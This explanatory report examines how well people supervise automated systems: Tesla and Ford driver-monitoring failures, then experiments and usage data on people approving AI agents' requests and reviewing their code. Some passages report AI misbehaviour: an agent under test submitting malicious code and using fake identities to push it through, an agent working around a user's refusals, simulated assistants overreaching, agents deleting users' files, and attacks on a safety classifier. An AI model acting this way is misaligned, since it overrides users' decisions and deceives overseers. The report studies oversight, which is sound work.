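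In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked, and it gave its reasons in a letter to Tesla the following month. Twenty cars had crashed with the new software installed. Nine hit something in their path, six lost control on a slippery road, and five crashed after the driver accidentally cancelled the steering assistance while the speed control stayed on. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the old and new software began to issue warnings. Owners also had to turn on the single-pull option themselves, and could turn it off again. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics, in *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

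The camera test is stronger evidence against the remedy than the crash count. Twenty crashes could mean that the remedy failed or that it greatly reduced crashes, depending on how far the updated cars had driven and how often cars crashed before the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with Autopilot and the number of hands-on warnings, both before and after the update. The number of warnings alone would be hard to interpret, because stricter software should produce more warnings even if drivers behave better.

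NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026. Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) by January, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This completion rate does not measure how the software affects drivers.

Other inquiries have moved faster, but they mainly concern how Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, drives. One covers traffic violations, and another, which NHTSA escalated in March 2026, covers poor visibility. In September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether the agency had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when the cabin camera is blocked. The agency's own testers had raised the problem more than two years earlier. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that companies' crash filings list three more fatal crashes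 with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving reported as on. Redactions in the published records make it harder for outsiders to judge what part the driver's attention played.

### Two crashes with a camera watching

Ford's BlueCruise has a mode that does not require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the system warns drivers who look away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. The NTSB investigated two crashes in early 2024 in which BlueCruise was on in this mode and neither the driver nor the car braked.

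In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the stopped car's driver. A camera recorded where the Ford driver looked in the last five seconds: the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but the system classed him as attentive because every glance at the road reset the timer. A glance of less than half a second was enough to reset it, as a nudge on the wheel is in systems that check for hands on the wheel.

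In the 30 seconds before the crash, the driver looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, expects a car to warn drivers who look away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and the count resets only after they look at the road for 2 seconds. A system that met this standard should have given another warning. That warning might not have prevented the crash, because the driver had already received two, 29 and 8 seconds beforehand, and had gone back to the screen after both.

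In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at about 72 mph in a 45-mph work zone struck two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. The Ford driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using a phone. The car's driver-facing camera recorded her as facing the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. Investigators put another person in the same position in an identical model and found that the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight.

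A hands-on requirement might have helped in the San Antonio crash, because the driver was not touching the wheel and a torque sensor is meant to trigger a warning in that case. The Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on the wheel, which might have been enough to prevent a warning.

| What the driver is doing | Torque sensor | Gaze camera |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road with a still hand on the wheel | May give an unnecessary reminder | Recognises that the driver is looking ahead |
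| Looking down at a phone while moving the wheel | Misses it | Catches it if the glance lasts long enough |
| Glancing repeatedly at the central screen | Misses it if the wheel moves now and then | Misses it unless the software adds up the glances |
| Looking at a phone in line with the road | Misses it if the wheel moves now and then | May misclassify it, as Ford's did |
| Looking ahead but daydreaming | Misses it if the wheel moves now and then | Usually misses it |

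A camera is a better check than a torque sensor because it measures something much closer to attention. The NTSB also considers Ford's use of both methods an improvement on torque alone. The camera's advantage depends heavily on its software. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Mueller says that many vehicles don't adequately monitor whether the driver is watching the road, and many give reminders too late or too gently.

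Direct evidence that cameras prevent more crashes than torque sensors is lacking. The NTSB cites an IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars in which those with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. That result casts doubt on the safety benefit of partial automation, but the study didn't compare ways of monitoring the driver.

Official crash reports can't supply the missing evidence, because differences between Tesla's and Ford's totals mostly reflect how well each company finds out about its crashes. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation, about 85% of the American total, while Ford reported about 35. Tesla's cars automatically alert the company to most of the incidents it reports, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened.

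### From hands to eyes

Some cars let the driver adjust the steering without switching the automation off, so the driving itself provides evidence of attention, as it does for American locomotive alerters. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), people used to such systems are more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than people whose systems switch off when they steer. The two groups chose different cars and may have differed in other ways. Still, this design avoids a weakness of reminders, since a useful steering correction is harder to make without looking at the road.

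Regulators are moving towards monitoring drivers with cameras, and in some places towards relaxing hands-on requirements. The European Union has required systems that monitor gaze and warn distracted drivers in new models since 2024, and in all new vehicles since July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) records that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on drowsiness warnings that year by 35 votes to none.

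UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) governs the approval of cars with partial automation ("driver control assistance systems") and came into force on 22 September 2024. A draft amendment from March 2026 would change how a car must detect a disengaged driver and what counts as looking at the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft amendments for a Supplement to the 01 series* (2026). An April proposal would let cars omit hands-on requests on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026).

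A UN working party has also adopted a broader set of draft amendments and sent them on for approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed their improved driver monitoring but worried that more hands-off driving would bring these systems too close to full automation. The Ford crashes lend some support to that concern, because a car without hands-on reminders depends entirely on how well its camera can detect where the driver is looking.

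The United States has no equivalent standard for driver monitoring. In March 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances and can distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. NHTSA had presented early results from its own research in November 2025, but the NTSB found that NHTSA had made no regulatory progress.

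## Experiments on people approving AI agents' actions

A car's camera can check where a driver is looking, but a person who approves an AI agent's actions also has to judge each request. Researchers can measure that judgment by mixing requests that people should refuse with harmless ones and counting the refusals. Three experiments in 2026 used this method, with coding commands, everyday errands and office documents. The share of bad requests that people refused ranged from 14% to 76%. Only the coding experiment, which Anthropic commissioned, measured whether people got worse as they answered more prompts.

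### One dangerous command per session

In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts of a coding session. Only the text on the screen was changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

With so many testers, chance should move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The artificial setting is a bigger problem, because some testers may have approved the command knowing it could not damage anything they cared about. In the earlier banking study, people using their own passwords were half as likely to ignore every warning sign as people playing a role. If real stakes halved the approvals here too, people would still approve 43% of the dangerous commands.

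Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and its own classifier did far better. The research company that hired the testers recorded their decisions, which offers some protection against bias. But Anthropic's article doesn't explain who chose the commands or how many different ones there were, and a set that suited the classifier would exaggerate its lead. The article also calls the participants "professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in a chart caption. The difference matters because developers should have found the commands easier to understand.

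The informativeness ratio also depends on how often the testers approved safe commands, which Anthropic doesn't report. Users' 97% approval rate in real work is a reasonable stand-in, since nearly all of those requests are probably safe. Dividing it by the testers' 86.4% approval rate for dangerous commands gives a ratio of about 1.1. Even if the testers had approved every safe command, the ratio would be only 1.16. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a ratio of 1.1 means that about 1 in 1,100 approved requests is harmful.

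### After fifty prompts

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, automatization, vigilance decline and the low-prevalence effect all predict such a drop, so this result doesn't help distinguish between them.

It is also unclear how much of the fall came from repetition. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. That would not matter if the timing of each dangerous command had been random, but Anthropic says only that it came "partway through" the session. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have made up a larger share of the group that reached 50 prompts. Anthropic also doesn't report the size of that group, so the 5% could be based on a small number of people.

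Even if repetition caused the entire fall, it explains only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands. They approved about 83% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, so they would still approve most of them if a remedy kept them as attentive as they were at the start. Some testers may have already had a habit of approving from earlier work with agents. Others may have trusted the agent or not understood the command.

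A browser game provides weaker evidence of a decline. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under a time limit. Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 of their decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then more towards the end of a run. Wauters notes that players may have been rushing near the end to fit in more commands before time ran out.

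### Errands nobody asked for

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and planning. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 *overreached*, going beyond those tasks.

One group of 34 people approved or refused each action. For a second group of 44, an AI model let 8 actions run and sent the other 10 to the participant. The remaining 35 people wrote rules in advance about which kinds of action the assistant could take. The table shows how often people approved each overreaching action when prompted.

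| Overreaching action | Person approves every action | AI model reviews first | Person writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
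| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who decided on every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so their informativeness ratio was about 2.3. They spent a total of 142 seconds on average on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

Overreach is not always harmful. Most people apparently thought the call to the airport was helpful, and they may have been right. If the call is excluded, the group that decided on every action approved 32% of the remaining overreach, and its ratio rises to 2.9. Yan also told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, and nobody lost real money or privacy.

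Still, some approvals contradicted what participants had said they wanted. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should take certain actions automatically, ask first or never take them. In the group that wrote rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but an eight-word request in the middle of a busy day may also be easier to accept than the same idea in a questionnaire.

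The AI model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participant, along with three necessary ones. Overreach made up 70% of the prompts in that group, compared with 39% for people who decided on every action. The low-prevalence effect would suggest a higher catch rate in the first group, but that group approved slightly more of the overreach. Both shares are far above the rates at which the effect is strongest, so this is a weak test, but it suggests that removing harmless prompts won't necessarily make people stricter about the rest.

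### Rules written in advance

Participants who wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Such rules could reduce rubber-stamping, because a person decides once, while thinking about the question, and doesn't have to decide again in the middle of a task.

People put off most of the decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that these rules sent back to them. Another 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. In total, 148 of the 245 overreaching actions (60%) went ahead. After statistical adjustment, the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group than among people who decided on every action (95% confidence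 interval 8 to 32 points). The difference between this group and the group with an AI model was smaller and was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

People with the strongest objections would have chosen "never", so those who still saw a prompt may have been more willing to approve it. That can't explain the whole difference, because the 60% includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan's experiment can't show the cause. Perhaps people relaxed because they felt they had already set limits, but participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

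Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the original random assignment, which could have made the groups less comparable. The gap was slightly larger in the original sample, at 25 points, though only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

Choosing "ask" was understandable, since participants did not know what the assistant would request. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although a "never" rule would have blocked both overreaching actions without blocking any necessary ones. For the other three kinds of action, "never" would also have blocked useful work.

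### What a prompt shows

Sometimes even a careful person can't judge a request from the approval prompt. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file's name looks ordinary, but the prompt, though accurate, doesn't show that the file contains the detailed records the user wanted to keep private.

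In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prompts help with such requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs, with 20 people per design.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Informativeness ratio | Median time per decision |
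|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.6 | 33.2 seconds |

People approved 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the richest prompt than with the plainest, but only 6 points fewer harmless ones. The richest prompt therefore helped them tell the two apart, whereas the ten-second delay in the fake game experiment mostly made them refuse more often.

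Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two designs contained identical facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organization. After adjustment, people approved harmful requests 7.9 points less often with the organized version, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more, so organizing the facts may have helped a good deal or not at all. The organized version saved people about five seconds per decision. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each design.

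*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues note that a display from that work helped people find errors faster but gave them false confidence.

Reading the most detailed prompt took 17 seconds longer than reading the plainest. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, as assumed before, the extra reading would save as much time as it took only if each harmful request destroyed at least 15 hours of work, even ignoring the harmless requests that people wrongly refused. Seventeen seconds is a lot to add to a prompt that appears a hundred times a day, but it is reasonable for a rare request that could expose a company's records.

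Twelve decisions are also too few to show whether people would keep reading these prompts. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when harmful requests are rare, and recommend that later studies vary how often such requests appear.

### Catch rates and the frequency of harm

The experiment with the rarest harmful requests had by far the lowest catch rate.

| Experiment | Harmful share of requests | Catch rate | Harmless requests approved | Informativeness ratio |
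|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% | 97% (from real use) | 1.1 |
| Wauters, browser game | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure | At most 3.0 |
| Yan, person approves every action | 39% | 59.7% | 94.1% | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, plainest prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, richest prompt | 50% | 75.8% | 85.8% | 3.6 |

This pattern fits the low-prevalence effect, but the five rows can't establish it because they compare different people doing different tasks. Where half the requests were harmful, the catch rate still varied by 31 points depending on what the prompt showed.

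The browser game is the closest comparison to Anthropic's study because both used coding commands. Players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous. Players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about a third of the commands. The gap suggests that many people can recognize a dangerous command when they expect one, and that Anthropic's testers mostly weren't looking. But the players had chosen to play a game about security, so they may also have known more about it.

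Rarity alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large. In Wolfe's search experiment, making targets rare multiplied the odds of a miss by about 5.7. The same increase in odds would raise the players' miss rate from 11.7% to roughly 43%, half of what Anthropic found. This is a rough calculation from a very different task, but it suggests that low stakes, trust in the agent and the distraction of having a coding task to finish may also contribute.

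About 35% of players in the game caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A programmer who blocked more than a fifth of safe commands at work would soon be tempted to turn the prompts off.

### People and automated reviewers

In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6, or about 5%, of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. Stopping every command that either a tester or the classifier refused would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

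The comparison covers only missed dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would miss none, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands its classifier blocked in this trial. Without that number, nobody can calculate the classifier's informativeness ratio, although its 11% miss rate means the ratio could be as high as 9.

Hossain and colleagues do give both figures for their own automated monitor, which tracks where the contents of each file came from. They tested it on 120 harmful and 120 harmless requests. If the software blocks every request the monitor flags or can't assess, 7 harmful requests and 113 harmless ones get through, a ratio of about 16. The best prompt design gave people a ratio of 3.6. But the researchers also built the test, and the monitor had a complete record of the agent's actions. With gaps in the record, it detected only 64% of the violations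 that depended on earlier steps.

Automated reviewers also do worse against deliberate attempts to fool them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed in August 2026 that the classifier was a better safeguard than constant approvals, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its resistance to malicious instructions.

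An automated reviewer can lose its advantage if a person makes the final decision. The model in Yan's experiment flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people then approved 46.1% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

### Checking an agent's finished work

As agents work for longer without stopping, people increasingly approve finished work instead of single actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a fault that the checks missed in two. The researchers told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

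Participants found and fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had performed, and in the next three tasks they fixed 51%. The feedback may explain the improvement, but everyone received it, so practice could also be responsible. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

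A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a hidden fault came straight after a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. If the gap holds up in a larger study, one correct task may be enough to undo the effect of a recent failure.

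People can also examine an agent's work closely and still agree with it for poor reasons. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts carry out a statistical analysis with an AI agent. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, but would have chosen it only about half the time if they had decided independently.

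Neither option was wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often analysts caught bad recommendations, and following good advice is not rubber-stamping. But the analysts seldom recognized how much the agent had influenced them. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments and only 15% mentioned it. An auditor reading those explanations would find reasons for every decision but little sign that a coin flip had settled most of them.

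## Usage records and interviews from people who supervise AI agents

Anthropic's planted-command trial measured how often people approve a request they should refuse. Usage records don't show which requests should have been refused, but they cover people working on their own projects. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it had published earlier that year. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

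### Approved commands and rejected plans

Users approve about 97% of requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. This may be true, but careful people would also approve nearly all requests when the requests are mostly safe. If only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, at least 29 of the about 30 that users refuse are harmless.

Many of these refusals probably have little to do with danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

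Users reject plans 13 times as often as commands, which is more informative than the 97% figure because it shows they are willing to say no to Claude Code. Rejecting a plan can prevent hours of wasted effort because the plan describes the work before it begins. Users have less reason to study a command, which usually appears in the middle of a task and covers only one step.

Even so, the contrast doesn't prove that users ignore commands. A plan offers more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe one because they prefer a different approach. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logs from real coding sessions, also shows that users readily object to an agent's work, since they interrupted the agent or pushed back against its response in about half of their exchanges.

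### Turning the prompts off

The approval rate excludes actions that users have chosen not to be asked about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let Claude Code run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Some of these rules allow much more than they appear to. A rule that permits any Python program permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic reports that 43% have rules of this kind and another 5% allow every shell command, though it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with rules.

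Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have used this bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

A standing rule can be sensible, since a programmer who knows that a test command is safe gains nothing by approving it a hundred times. But a rule that allows all Python programs also allows programs the agent has not written yet. Changing a setting takes deliberate effort, so these figures suggest that many users have noticed the prompts and decided they aren't worth the interruption, which rational neglect explains better than habituation does.

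Some users may be replacing approval of each action with watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting takes less effort than approving every action, but a destructive command may finish before anyone can stop it.

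Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and in auto mode. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live company database.

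This is some evidence that manual approval lets serious mistakes through, but the users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes by hand, so users who follow that advice do their riskiest work under manual approval. The 6.3% also applies only to flagged sessions, so the rate in ordinary work is presumably much lower.

### Seven months of code reviews

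To find out whether people become less careful, researchers need to follow the same people over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents in public projects. The data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. A reviewer could approve the code, request changes or just comment.

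| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The 14.5-point rise in approval may exaggerate how much individuals changed. The researchers pooled everyone's reviews in order of experience, and depending on how they did this, the last tenth of reviews may come mainly from the busiest reviewers. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews avoids this problem, though it also makes a gradual trend look smaller. In that comparison, average approval rose by 6.1 points, from 30.5% to 36.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

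In the same projects, approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. These are monthly totals for groups of reviewers that only partly overlap, and too few reviewers had enough reviews in both periods for the researchers to measure how individuals changed.

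Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because reviewers' comments fell by 22%, and reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more code but inspected it just as closely.

But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely someone reads. Reviewers comment largely when they find something wrong, so if the code improved, a person who read every line would also approve more and comment less. The study did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the seven months. The typical pull request stayed about the same size, but it could still have contained fewer mistakes.

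The researchers also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. This makes it less likely that improvements in the agents caused the whole rise. The rise could still reflect earned trust, because people may have learned which tasks to give the agents and how to describe them.

Workload could have contributed too. The median time from submitting a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes waiting time, so the increase suggests a growing backlog. But a backlog should also have made reviewers more lenient towards code written by people, unless they saved effort only on the agents' code. Reviews that took longer were not significantly more likely to end in approval.

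The rise in approval is well supported, but earned trust explains it about as well as habituation does. Even in the last tenth, most reviews did not approve the code.

Human review can also stop a harmful change. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent that the institute was testing submitted malicious code to a real open-source project in July 2026 and used fake identities to press for its approval, but the project's human maintainer refused it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student had helped by warning that the code contained malware.

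### How users describe their own approvals

Records of clicks and comments can't show what people were thinking. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about their agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default.

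About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit the change. One interviewee described what sounds like habituation, worrying about permissions at first but eventually "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Another complained that having to click every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, which sounds more like rational neglect.

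Most respondents (76.6%) said they checked requests more carefully if the agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so if a request was unexpected. Nurses similarly reached patients with lethal heart rhythms much faster than they reached other patients. This selective attention works only if a dangerous request looks dangerous, and a deletion hidden inside a script may not.

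An agent may also work around a refusal. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee suspected that it had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting them. A user who refuses a command may be happy for the agent to find another route, or may have meant to rule out the whole approach.

The survey by Wu and colleagues shows that people can be careful about an agent's code but much less careful about its actions. They asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, including reading passwords and other secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to the internet. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of these kinds without close review, compared with 67% of the other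 developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

Reviewing the finished code can't fully make up for this. A command might copy a password to another computer without changing any of the code the developer later reads.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of problems and how carefully they reviewed actions. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

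Some of these approvals were probably reasonable. A developer may recognise a familiar command at a glance, and Wu and colleagues deliberately treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake. The 61% comes from volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so it is not a measured rate of careless approval. The developers' answers are most useful for showing that people who review code carefully may still give approvals carelessly.

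### Lapses that users don't notice

People can report a lapse only if they know it happened. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before running their experiment with coding tasks. One interviewee knew when they were accepting work without checking it, and called this a problem of discipline. Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Several noticed only when something went wrong, such as an AI system citing an article that didn't exist.

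The coding experiment shows why a person might honestly believe they had checked an agent's work. Participants went beyond the compulsory automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden fault, but fixed the fault in only 28. Often the extra effort was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example might not expose this mistake, but a participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Across all the tasks with hidden faults, there were 35 cases in which participants produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, but in five of them they didn't recognise what it meant.

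Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether participants had dealt with the hidden fault. They took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The extra time may not have caused the success, since fixing a fault also takes time. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by how many tests they ran or comments they wrote could easily miss this kind of work.

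### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They judged that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions go ahead automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

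Turning off approval prompts, rubber-stamping them, and approving uninformative ones are different failures. A user who has turned off the prompts can't rubber-stamp them, and a user who reads an uninformative prompt carefully may still approve something harmful. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. The widespread use of bypass mode in Claude Code makes this plausible, but reports of lost files are better evidence of what happened after someone turned off a safeguard than of why they turned it off. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection simply for convenience, so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

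Like accident investigations, the 290 reports can't show how often approval fails, and 83 of them describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm. User review was a less common factor than mistakes by the AI model (168 reports) or flaws in the software that runs its commands (218). But among reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described at least some permanent loss.

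## Trials of fewer, ranked and tested prompts

Many people who supervise AI agents deal with excessive prompts by turning the prompts off. Less drastic remedies include removing the prompts least worth answering, ranking the rest, making dangerous requests hard to approve, letting authorization lapse unless somebody renews it, and testing reviewers with planted requests. Hospitals have run most of the trials, and they usually counted prompts or measured treatment rather than how much attention people paid to the prompts.

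Many of these trials are also weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only 2 of 13 randomized trials hid upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants, and that only about a fifth of the before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes.

### Removing alarms that need no action

Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center had cut its audible alarms by 89%. Many had been heart-rate alarms that stopped by themselves before a nurse acted. The hospital changed the limits so that fewer alarms sounded, and required nurses to deal with each one that did. The alarm count doesn't measure whether nurses responded better afterwards, which would take something like the video recordings from Philadelphia. Even if they did, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

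Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) found in a Texas pilot project that new default alarm settings and a standard training session were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*).

Hospitals can reduce alarms without switching off monitoring. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes an intensive care unit that silenced alarms for premature heartbeats but still displayed them on screen. The unit also lowered its blood oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the alarm delay from 10 to 15 seconds. Brief dips then trigger fewer alarms, but the monitor also no longer sounds an alarm for a patient whose blood oxygen stays at 89%.

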